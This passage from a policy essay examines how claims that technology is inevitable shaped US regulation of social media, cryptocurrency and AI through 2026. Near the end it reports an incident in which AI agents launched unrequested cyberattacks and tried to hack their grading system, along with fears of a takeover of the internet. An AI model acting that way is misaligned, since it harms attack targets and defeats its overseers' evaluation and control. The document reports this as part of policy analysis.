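States have been more active than Congress. By the end of 2025 about twenty had general privacy laws, mostly weaker than California's. Utah passed a law in 2023 that required parents' consent for minors' accounts, and New York voted in 2024 to restrict addictive feeds for children. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many of the child-safety laws on First Amendment free-speech grounds. Judges have blocked several of them, including Utah's and a 2022 California law on the design of services for children. Australia hardly faces this obstacle because its constitution has no general right to free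 speech.

The largest constraint on the companies in 2026 came from trials. Thousands of families, school districts and states have sued over harm to children. Because Section 230 would normally defeat a claim about a post, the plaintiffs argue instead that features the companies designed themselves, such as endless scrolling, kept children hooked and damaged their mental health. Meta lost a verdict in New Mexico on 24 March, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who began using their platforms as a child. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said that the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children is over".

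The Los Angeles award was only $6 million. A judge refused to overturn it (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by states, which ended a federal trial in California before Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October Meta also settled with a teenager during a trial over whether its products had caused her depression and eating disorder (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

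As in Germany, courts were less exposed than legislators to the companies' popularity, but litigation is a slow way to make rules. A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and an appeals court could still decide that Section 230 covers design. In December 2026, Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States had still never regulated the main problems in the markets run by the big technology companies. They call the result "regulatory debt", which builds up when a government relies on laws written for other purposes.

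### Who made the claim and who acted on it

Social media executives made fewer inevitability claims than their reputation suggests, and few of those were about law. Zuckerberg said in 2010 that norms had changed, and Schmidt presented Google's storage of searches as something search engines simply do. Both remarks could discourage people from objecting, but neither man was advising legislators to wait. The industry asked legislators for rules based on individual control and, after California acted, for a federal law that would override state laws.

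The evidence that officials held back because of claims of inevitability is very strong for 1997 and weak afterwards. The Clinton administration said that regulation would probably be outdated by the time it was enacted, and told agencies to refrain. No comparable statement has surfaced from the people who blocked the later bills. Pelosi objected to preemption, House Republicans worried about censorship, and the judges who blocked state laws cited the First Amendment. The assumptions of 1997 may still have kept Congress from creating agencies and hiring staff, even without anyone repeating them. That would be an example of Dotson's non-decisions, which leave little evidence.

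The United States was late to adopt constraining rules, but only on some subjects. It regulated online copyright and the collection of young children's data in 1998, before Facebook existed. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law for adults, while the EU's stricter law has applied since May 2018. Britain's duties on the design of products for children took effect in July 2025. The American bill that would create similar duties was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate in August 2026, more than four years after its introduction. Britain took more than six years to get from its first plan to those duties, so much of the American delay may be the normal time such a law takes.

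## Cryptocurrency: from "cannot be stopped" to asking for a law

Unlike Uber and Facebook, Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, has no offices, staff or bank accounts that a court could reach. Its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, designed it that way partly to make it hard for governments to shut down. In November 2008 a reader of a cryptography mailing list objected that code would not solve a political problem. Nakamoto replied that governments were good at "cutting off the heads" of centrally controlled networks like Napster, but that networks without a centre seemed to be holding their own. Nakamoto hoped only to win "a new territory of freedom for several years".

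The claim that nobody could stop bitcoin was stronger than the same claim about a taxi app. But most of the companies built around bitcoin were as easy to find as Uber, and by 2019 some of them were asking Congress for a new law.

### What a government can ban

A cryptocurrency is a shared record, or ledger, of who owns how many coins. A bank keeps its ledger on its own computers, so a court can order it to freeze an account. But thousands of computers around the world each hold a full copy of bitcoin's ledger, and anyone can add another. To pay someone, an owner broadcasts a message signed with a secret key. The computers check the signature, and "miners", who compete to add entries in return for new coins, write the payment into the ledger. A government that wants to stop the payment has no company to instruct, so it would have to find the owner, cut off the internet traffic or take over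 most of the network's mining power. The technical part of the claim that cryptocurrency "cannot be stopped" is therefore largely correct.

Most customers rarely use this machinery directly. They buy coins with ordinary money through an exchange, a company that usually also holds the coins for them and needs a bank to operate. Stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, also depend on companies, because somebody has to hold the dollars that back them. The largest issuers can freeze the tokens at a particular address. Governments can license exchanges, set what stablecoin issuers must hold in reserve and decide how far banks may deal with exchanges and issuers.

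In *Oral Statement*, Gensler (2019), then teaching at MIT, told a House committee that this approach had limits. He said that regulating one company's digital wallet would not stop people who held their own keys from trading in countries with lax rules, and he saw no easy way to keep criminals from using tokens. Two years later he became chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of investments, and took many of the largest crypto companies to court. He could think the companies were worth regulating even if he believed the network could not be fully controlled.

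In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a decentralised program that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Nobody could switch it off, including its developers. But the stablecoin issuer Circle froze its tokens at the sanctioned addresses, and use of the mixer fell sharply. Like most bans, the sanctions did not end use entirely. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction code that nobody owned, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. A jury later convicted one of the developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

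China has gone much further. Its central bank barred banks from handling bitcoin in December 2013. In September 2017 the authorities outlawed sales of new tokens to the public and closed the country's exchanges, and in 2021 they banned mining and declared all cryptocurrency business illegal. According to the central bank, the yuan's share of world bitcoin trading fell from over 90% to under 1% after the exchanges closed, though fee-free trading had inflated the earlier figure. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China had 46% of the world's bitcoin mining power in April 2021, none in July and more than 20% by September, as miners resumed in secret. Chinese users kept trading through foreign exchanges and private deals. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that they received about $86 billion in cryptocurrency in the year to June 2023.

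Bitcoin survived China's mining ban. The network's computing power roughly halved but recovered by the end of the year, mostly because miners moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. Bitcoin's supporters were right that one country couldn't shut it down, but China did drive out an industry it had once dominated. It used capital controls, internet censorship and state-owned banks to do so, and few democracies have all of these or want them.

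### The first American rules

American regulators started early, when Bitcoin was four years old and all the bitcoins in existence were worth little more than half a billion dollars. In March 2013 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, without waiting for Congress, issued guidance on how existing law against money laundering applied to virtual currency. Businesses that exchanged virtual currency for money had to register, monitor their customers and report suspicious transactions. The Treasury did not place these requirements on people who merely spent bitcoins, and it left the network itself unregulated.

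Enforcing these rules took longer. Binance, which opened in 2017 and became the world's largest exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking them and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

New York went further than the federal government. Its financial regulator, Benjamin Lawsky, proposed a special licence for virtual-currency businesses in July 2014 and adopted it in June 2015. Companies with this "BitLicense" had to hold capital, protect customers' coins, maintain a cybersecurity programme and get approval for new products. At least ten companies stopped serving the state instead of applying. One of them, the exchange Kraken, published a farewell comparing the licence to a monster it didn't dare to fight. Circle received the first BitLicense in September 2015, and by the end of 2017 it was one of only a handful of companies that held one.

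Critics of the BitLicense say it drove away small firms that could not afford to apply, and they are probably right. Their criticism also assumes that a single state's rule can change what crypto companies do. Lawsky adopted a constraining rule while the industry was small, much as Collingridge's dilemma would recommend, with the expected drawback that nobody yet knew which precautions were worth the burden on firms.

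The SEC had to decide whether existing law covered new tokens. Under a 1946 Supreme Court decision about shares in an orange grove, an arrangement is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. In July 2017 the SEC announced that this test could apply to tokens. A company selling a token that met the test had to register the sale and publish information about itself, or qualify for an exemption. The SEC sued sellers one at a time rather than writing special rules for tokens, and sometimes acted before a product reached the public. The messaging company Telegram, for instance, raised $1.7 billion for a planned cryptocurrency, but a judge blocked its release in March 2020 and the company returned $1.2 billion to investors.

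### Libra and the "unstoppable force"

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that an association of companies would run and back with a reserve of ordinary currencies and government debt. Facebook had more than two billion users, so Libra might have become widely used almost at once. The House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on it within a month.

McHenry (2019), the committee's senior Republican, came closer to repeating an inevitability claim in full than any official in the disputes over Uber or Facebook. In *Hearing of the House Financial Services Committee*, he called the world that Nakamoto had envisioned "an unstoppable force" and said that "governments cannot stop this innovation". According to Bitcoin Magazine, he added while delivering the speech that those who had tried "have already failed". He then argued that Congress should try to understand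 Libra before anyone prohibited it. The Democratic chairwoman, Maxine Waters, wanted Facebook to halt the project until Congress and the regulators had examined it, according to *House Financial Services Committee Hearing on Facebook's Digital Currency*, a summary by SIFMA, a financial trade association.

McHenry extended his argument from bitcoin, a decentralised network, to Libra, a company's product. He had good evidence that governments couldn't eliminate bitcoin, but Libra had a sponsor, an association in Geneva and partners that included Visa and Mastercard. In October 2019 Sherrod Brown and another Democratic senator warned the heads of Visa, Mastercard and the payments firm Stripe that joining would bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. All three withdrew that week. Soon afterwards, Mark Zuckerberg promised Congress that Facebook would not take part in a launch without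 American regulators' approval. *Libra Will Push Ahead Despite Trial on US Innovation, Says Congressman* (Rick D., 2019) reported that McHenry was still confident the currency would launch eventually.

Libra never launched. The association renamed the project Diem, reduced it to a dollar stablecoin and sold what was left to a bank in January 2022. Its chief executive said talks with federal regulators had made clear that "the project could not move ahead". David Marcus, who had led the work at Facebook, later called this "100% a political kill" and said the team had answered every legal objection.

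Marcus's complaint has some merit, because officials stopped Libra through warnings and withheld approval, without adopting a rule that a court could review. They also had unusually favourable conditions. Libra had no users who would miss it, so Facebook's platform power was little help, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal was only a year old. But Congress kept its power to decide without knowing exactly what harm Libra would do, because regulators made Facebook wait while they found out.

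Two weeks after the House hearing, the Senate Banking Committee held its own on digital currencies. Its Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, used inevitability as a reason to legislate. In the transcript, *Examining Regulatory Frameworks for Digital Currencies and Blockchain* (2020), he called the technologies "inevitable", said that the United States should lead in developing them, and concluded that this "cannot happen without clear rules of the road".

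Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, told the same hearing that within a decade billions of people would use digital currencies on their phones and payments would be free. He also asked Congress for new laws that would define digital assets as a separate class, with "appropriate rules and exemptions". Circle was moving its international business out of the country and had obtained a licence in Bermuda. Modern Consensus' *Cryptocurrency experts tell Senate innovation requires regulation* (2019) attributed the move to American inaction, but Allaire complained that the rules were both "uncertain and restrictive". Those are different problems, because a law that clearly prohibited Circle's products would have ended the uncertainty without giving him what he wanted.

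Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, answered the appeal to progress by reminding the witnesses that bankers had called subprime mortgages innovative before the 2008 financial crisis.

### FTX and the laws that were ready for it

The next person to ask Congress for a law was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, was one of the largest in the world. In 2022 he lobbied for a Senate bill that would have put trading in bitcoin and similar assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them because it had lent about $8 billion of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

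A few days after the collapse, a Vox reporter asked him in private messages whether his support for regulation had been for show. He replied that it was "just PR" and that regulators "make everything worse". He later said he had been venting. His messages are the clearest evidence that a crypto executive privately despised the rules he publicly asked for, but he was not a typical executive and had just lost his company.

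The bill Bankman-Fried had supported stalled, partly because he had supported it. The CFTC could still punish fraud in the bitcoin market but had no general power to supervise the exchanges, which was the gap the bill was supposed to fill. LedgerX, an FTX derivatives exchange that the CFTC did supervise, still had its customers' money. Japan offers a better comparison because it had regulated ordinary exchanges since 2017, after the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox lost hundreds of thousands of bitcoins. Its law required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own. Customers of FTX's Japanese branch could withdraw their money from February 2023, while most other FTX customers waited two years or more for the bankruptcy court.

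In Europe, negotiators had already agreed on a law when FTX failed. The European Commission had proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, in September 2020, partly because Libra had alarmed finance ministers. The EU adopted it in May 2023. Its stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024 and the rest that December, with a transition period for existing firms until July 2026. Exchanges need a licence and must keep customers' assets separate from their own, and stablecoin issuers need authorisation and full reserves. The regulation doesn't cover services without any intermediary, so the EU's rules, too, apply to companies.

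MiCA changed how firms behaved. Tether, which issues the world's most popular stablecoin, chose not to seek authorisation, and the main exchanges stopped offering its dollar token to European customers. MiCA also accommodates the industry, because a company licensed in one member country can operate in all of them. The law took over four years to go from proposal to full application, which is about normal for a large EU law but longer than Japan needed.

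### The industry pays for a friendlier Congress

Under Gensler, the SEC brought more cases after FTX failed. In June 2023 it sued Binance and Coinbase, the largest American exchange, for operating without registering as securities exchanges. Coinbase had been in business since 2012, and the SEC had allowed it to sell its own shares to the public in 2021.

Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz responded by providing most of the money for Fairshake, a political committee that could spend unlimited sums on elections. Fairshake and two affiliates raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections and spent over $130 million, supporting candidates in both parties. They spent about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio and about $10 million on ads against Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California. The ads hardly mentioned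 cryptocurrency, which suggests that Fairshake didn't expect voters to care much about it. Uber, by contrast, had campaigned on its own popularity. AI companies have since copied Fairshake's approach to election spending.

Both candidates lost. Donald Trump won Ohio by eleven points, so Brown might have lost anyway, but other legislators could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the industry. Fairshake started 2026 with more than $190 million.

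Trump had promised to replace Gensler, and the SEC changed direction as soon as Trump took office. Free Writings' *SEC Proposes New Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) dates the change to January 2025, before the new chairman, Paul Atkins, arrived. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025.

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. The Senate had passed it by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. The act requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, publish the details monthly and follow rules against money laundering. It also bars them from paying interest to holders.

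The reserve requirement is a real constraint, since the CFTC had found that Tether held enough ordinary currency to back its tokens on only about 28% of days in a 26-month period from 2016 to 2018. But the Act also gave stablecoins the legal status the industry wanted and excluded them from the definition of a security. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) quotes the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, praising its "light-touch approach". The Act takes effect in January 2027 at the latest.

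### The CLARITY Act fails

The industry wanted a second law, on the much larger question of who regulates everything else in crypto. The CLARITY Act would divide that responsibility between the SEC and the CFTC. Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a bill-tracking summary, explains that a token would move from the SEC to the CFTC once its blockchain, the ledger it runs on, qualified as "mature". The bill would make exchanges register and keep customers' assets separate, but would exempt some decentralised services. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134.

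The bill took fourteen months to reach a vote in the Senate. Many Democrats thought it unacceptable to legislate for an industry in which the president's family had large investments. In July 2026 Republicans added ethics rules that covered the president, but Roll Call's *Revised GOP crypto package doesn't assuage Democrats' concerns* (2026) reported that Democrats were not persuaded. They also objected to how the bill divided power between regulators. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) notes that most of the authority would have gone to the CFTC, which is far smaller than the SEC. Critics believed that the companies had deliberately chosen the weaker regulator, but executives denied this.

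On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the bill, which needed 60 votes. CBS News reported that every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it. Some of those Democrats had voted for the GENIUS Act a year earlier, and Fairshake's money had not changed since then, so the threat of its spending evidently had limits.

The bill expires with the current Congress on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Daodu (2026) writes in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* that a last-minute vote is unlikely to succeed. He cites a report that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill of their own that would build on Maxine Waters's proposals to protect crypto investors. Eighteen years after bitcoin's launch, the new majority may therefore try to regulate the exchanges more strictly than the industry wants.

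Meanwhile, the SEC has offered the companies part of what they wanted. In August 2026 it proposed rules that would let a new project raise up to $5 million over four years, or a larger one up to $75 million a year, without full registration. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) explains that an issuer could also take its token out of the category of investment contracts by certifying that it had finished or permanently stopped the work it had promised buyers. The proposal would also override state registration requirements, much as the state laws backed by ride-hailing companies overrode city rules. The rules are not yet in force, and a later commission could rewrite them, which is one reason the industry still wants a statute.

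### Why would unstoppable companies want a law?

A Coinbase executive told NPR before the vote, "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated." PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously* (2026) described an industry that had spent years "begging Washington for clear rules". The apparent reversal from the view that governments are powerless is partly due to different people speaking. Nakamoto wanted money that needed no company, while Allaire ran a company, had taken New York's licence in 2015 and needed banks to work with him.

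The two positions are also compatible. If nobody can ban cryptocurrency, Congress has to choose which law to write, and the companies have a draft ready. Crapo made this argument in a short speech in 2019. McHenry, who had said that governments couldn't stop the innovation, became chairman of his committee in 2023 and led a predecessor of the CLARITY Act through the House the following year. Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner, also held both views. In 2020 she proposed a three-year exemption to let new token projects develop, and in 2021 she said that to ban bitcoin "you'd have to shut down the internet". For these officials, the claim that cryptocurrency couldn't be stopped ruled out a ban and made an accommodating law more urgent.

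Asking for a new law can still delay the enforcement of an old one. When the SEC sued Coinbase, the company argued that the commission had no authority to regulate such an important industry without clearer permission from Congress, which was then considering several bills. A judge rejected this argument in March 2024 and let most of the case proceed. If she had accepted it, any unfinished bill would have helped protect the company from existing law. The case ended because of an election, before a court decided whether Coinbase had broken the law.

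The Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, thinks the confusion was deliberate. Its *The Technobabble Defense* (2026) argues that crypto firms, like Uber, relied on slow enforcement and used technical language to suggest that familiar rules didn't apply. Regulatory entrepreneurship is a milder name for the same strategy. The comparison with Uber works well for a company that sold a token to raise money and called it something other than a security, but less well for bitcoin, which has no issuer and which the SEC never treated as a security.

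### Did the regulators refuse to write clear rules?

The companies blame the SEC for the delay. In July 2022 Coinbase formally asked it to write rules for digital assets, including how to tell which ones were securities. The SEC refused in December 2023, only after Coinbase had gone to court to demand an answer. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal and told it to provide a better explanation, but did not order it to write rules.

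Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes 'Regulation Crypto Assets,' Creating Tailored Crypto Offering Exemptions* (2026) notes that the August 2026 proposal was the SEC's first attempt at a system for selling these tokens, and that companies had previously relied on staff guidance and letters about individual cases. Atkins agrees with the industry's criticism of the old approach, which he described as fitting a "square peg in a round hole", according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from "Regulation by Enforcement"* (2026).

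Courts also disagreed with one another. In July 2023 a judge ruled that Ripple's direct sales of its token to institutions were sales of securities, but that its sales on public exchanges were not. A second judge in the same courthouse rejected that distinction within weeks. Banking regulators were even less open. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation sent private letters asking banks to pause work on cryptocurrency, and the public learned what they contained only after Coinbase sued to get them.

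Gensler replied that the law was already clear and that the companies didn't like it. He was right that a legal test can be hard to meet and still be clear, and it was fairly obvious how the test applied to many of the tokens sold in 2017. But he was less convincing about exchanges, which couldn't easily register under rules written for stockbrokers even if they wanted to. The industry's complaint explains why nobody adopted tailored rules between 2021 and 2024, but not why Congress left the CFTC without power over bitcoin exchanges, a gap that both the SEC's critics and its defenders acknowledged.

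### Who believed it, and which rules came late

Cryptocurrency's supporters made inevitability claims more openly than Uber or Facebook did, and with better reason. Nakamoto made a cautious technical claim in 2008, and executives later made bolder ones about adoption. Jack Dorsey, who ran Twitter and the payments company Square, predicted in 2018 that bitcoin would eventually become the world's single currency. But when companies spoke to Congress, they mostly warned that business would move abroad and asked for a law to keep it in the United States.

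Officials repeated the claim too. McHenry used it to argue against a hasty ban on Libra, which is nearly the kind of evidence the uptake test requires. But he was in the minority in 2019, and the officials with power over Libra stopped it. Neither he nor Crapo said exchanges should stay unregulated because regulation was futile. Nobody offered inevitability as a reason to vote against the Senate bill Bankman-Fried had supported or to deny the CFTC more power.

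As with ride-hailing, rules came late on some subjects but not on others. The United States applied its money-laundering rules to exchanges in 2013, before almost any other country, and New York began licensing exchanges two years later. Federal rules on stablecoin reserves will arrive about two and a half years after Europe's. The United States is much further behind in protecting customers' money on ordinary exchanges. Japan has required such protection since 2017 and the EU since the end of 2024, but in December 2026 an American with bitcoin on an exchange still depends mainly on state law and the company's own promises.

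## Artificial intelligence: the claim in Congress, and the companies' turn towards asking for rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI a mass-market product, on 30 November 2022. Within six months, senators were asking its chief executive, Sam Altman, how to regulate AI, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had run Facebook for fourteen years before Congress first called him to testify. But by December 2026 Congress had passed no law on how companies develop or release their most capable models. It had done more about particular uses of AI. In 2025, for example, it made publishing intimate deepfakes a crime.

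### Six Senate hearings

A Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Rachel Leach analysed them in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, covering 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages that expressed a general view of AI into themes. She found three themes that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and America must lead in it.

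Her clearest example of the second theme comes from Nvidia's William Dally, who told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said that the algorithms were public and that anyone could send AI software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had said at the first hearing, four months earlier, that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", so he can't have taken the phrase from Dally's testimony. Senators and executives may both have been repeating a phrase that many people were using in 2023.

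Blumenthal's remark came at the second hearing, after some experts had called for a pause in AI development. He said, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think there would be no laws to slow AI or shape it in any meaningful way. This goes further than the quotation. Blumenthal predicted that nobody would pause, and he seems to have regarded the lack of rules as a problem. Less than two months later, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan to make companies obtain a licence before developing powerful models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

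The study has other limits. Leach did the coding alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same themes. She presents representative quotations but doesn't count how often each theme came up. She is openly critical of the industry and describes AI models as machines that copy their training data, a view that the models' progress has since made harder to defend. Some of her examples depend on what she thinks a speaker assumed. Altman told senators that OpenAI could give society time to adjust to its technology, or could build a powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach accepts that he never called AI inevitable, but finds the idea implicit because he didn't mention the option of not building it. She also doesn't test whether the testimony affected legislation.

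Her most useful observation is that witnesses called AI inevitable but also warned that anything beyond light regulation would hold it back. These claims conflict if both are about whether AI will exist, but they are compatible if AI will be built somewhere regardless and regulation affects which country builds it. Her third theme links the claims in this way. Dally urged senators to protect the American lead, and another executive warned them against copying China's regulations. Later, politicians who opposed AI rules relied much more on this argument about a race than on the claim that the genie was out of the bottle.

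### State committees and the AI Now Institute

State governments also discussed AI as though it could not be avoided. *Regulating AI* examines the reports of 18 committees that state legislatures or governors set up to study the technology. It scores how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, including health and agriculture. Benefits got more attention than risks. In health, benefits received 63% of the possible points and risks 47%, and no report mentioned any risk in agriculture. Industry had a large part in some committees' work. Of 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups.

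New Jersey's committee urged the state government to start using AI, writing that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Believing that AI was coming made officials want to adopt it quickly, which could entrench it before they had decided on rules. But 15 of the 18 committees also listed responsible governance among their aims, and several recommended compulsory risk assessments. Vermont's committee advised against new regulations specific to AI, but it reported in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

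States with such committees don't seem to have legislated less. *Regulating AI* cites earlier research that found these states were more likely than others to pass consumer protection laws. It also reports that the number of state laws on AI rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. Many of these laws were narrow, and states that set up committees were probably already keener to regulate. Still, believing that AI was unavoidable evidently didn't lead state officials to think legislating was pointless.

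The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued more broadly in 2025 that a new "common sense" had made AI's current path appear inevitable and essential to American power, so that regulation came to look like needless friction. Its main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to document their safety precautions and submit to outside review. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff who were worried about safety, first opposed the bill and then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

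The dispute over California's SB 1047 is good evidence that companies' enthusiasm for rules faded when they saw an actual bill, but weaker evidence that claims of inevitability were the reason. Eight Democratic members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, worried about its effect on California's "innovation economy". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The veto therefore delayed California's constraints on AI developers by about a year and weakened them.

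### Attempts to bar state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate version, promoted by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Supporters of the ban said that companies couldn't comply with fifty sets of rules and that slowing them down would help China. Cruz's model was the Clinton administration's 1997 policy of regulating the internet lightly.

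The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Most state attorneys general had opposed it, and so had some prominent Republicans, including Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations. The main problem was that the ban would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The companies' complaint about conflicting laws was reasonable, as it had been with ride-hailing, but it didn't justify a decade with hardly any laws on AI.

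President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for ways to withhold broadband money from states whose laws they considered too strict. In the order he cited the burden on start-ups and a race with America's adversaries for supremacy in AI. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

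The officials behind these measures gave reasons that assume regulation works. AI Now notes that Trump described regulation as a way for the United States to lose the AI race, which could happen only if rules slowed American companies down.

By 2026 the main proposals to override state laws also included federal duties. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the most prominent, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It would require licensed outside evaluators to check the most capable models for catastrophic risks. In return, it would override state laws on the same subject, including SB 53 and newer laws in New York and Illinois. Unlike the 2025 ban, the act could subject a company to stricter regulation than before.

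### Election spending

AI companies and their investors also began spending heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political committee modelled on the crypto industry's Fairshake. It had more than $100 million in commitments. It said it wanted a single national policy and opposed rules that would help China overtake the United States. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees to support state politicians friendly to AI.

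The AI industry was less united than the crypto industry had been. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. A politician considering an AI bill could therefore expect money from both sides. Threats like the one against Bores may still have discouraged other legislators, but they would have done so through fear of losing an election, which doesn't require a belief that AI is unstoppable.

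### Europe postpones part of its AI law

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after it was first proposed. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loan applicants. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models that August. Most of the high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026.

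In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission refused, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the compliance deadline to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on these dates in May 2026.

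The Commission's main reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and companies can hardly prepare without them. The delay was also part of a wider effort to cut red tape and help European firms compete. The Act allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards were late, and a more willing Commission might have done so instead of waiting.

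AI Now had already noticed European policymakers losing enthusiasm for regulation in early 2025, when the Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. AI Now attributed the change to right-wing election gains, American pressure and a desire for Europe to have its own AI industry. All of these are reasons to fear the effects of regulation. The postponement clearly delays regulation, since a constraining rule will take effect about sixteen months later than the original law specified, but the official explanation doesn't rely on a claim of inevitability.

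### The companies ask for rules

The leading AI companies had proposed regulation before the autumn of 2026. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan. All three wanted independent testing and an American-led body to oversee it, but they disagreed about how large a role the US government should have.

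In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that government moves far too slowly for AI, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The Clinton White House and Uber had also started from the premise that government is slower than technology, but they concluded that governments should hold back, while Amodei wanted legislators to hurry.

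Amodei's request became more urgent on 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a group of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

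He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second needed the government's help, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

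Altman quickly endorsed the essay, and Hassabis and Elon Musk supported its general direction. The Trump administration was much less receptive. The president called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reported that Vice-President JD Vance asked why companies would want the government to regulate them, but was open to rules that dealt with the risks as long as they kept the United States ahead of China. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found members still divided, although a Senate committee was holding bipartisan talks that OpenAI supported.

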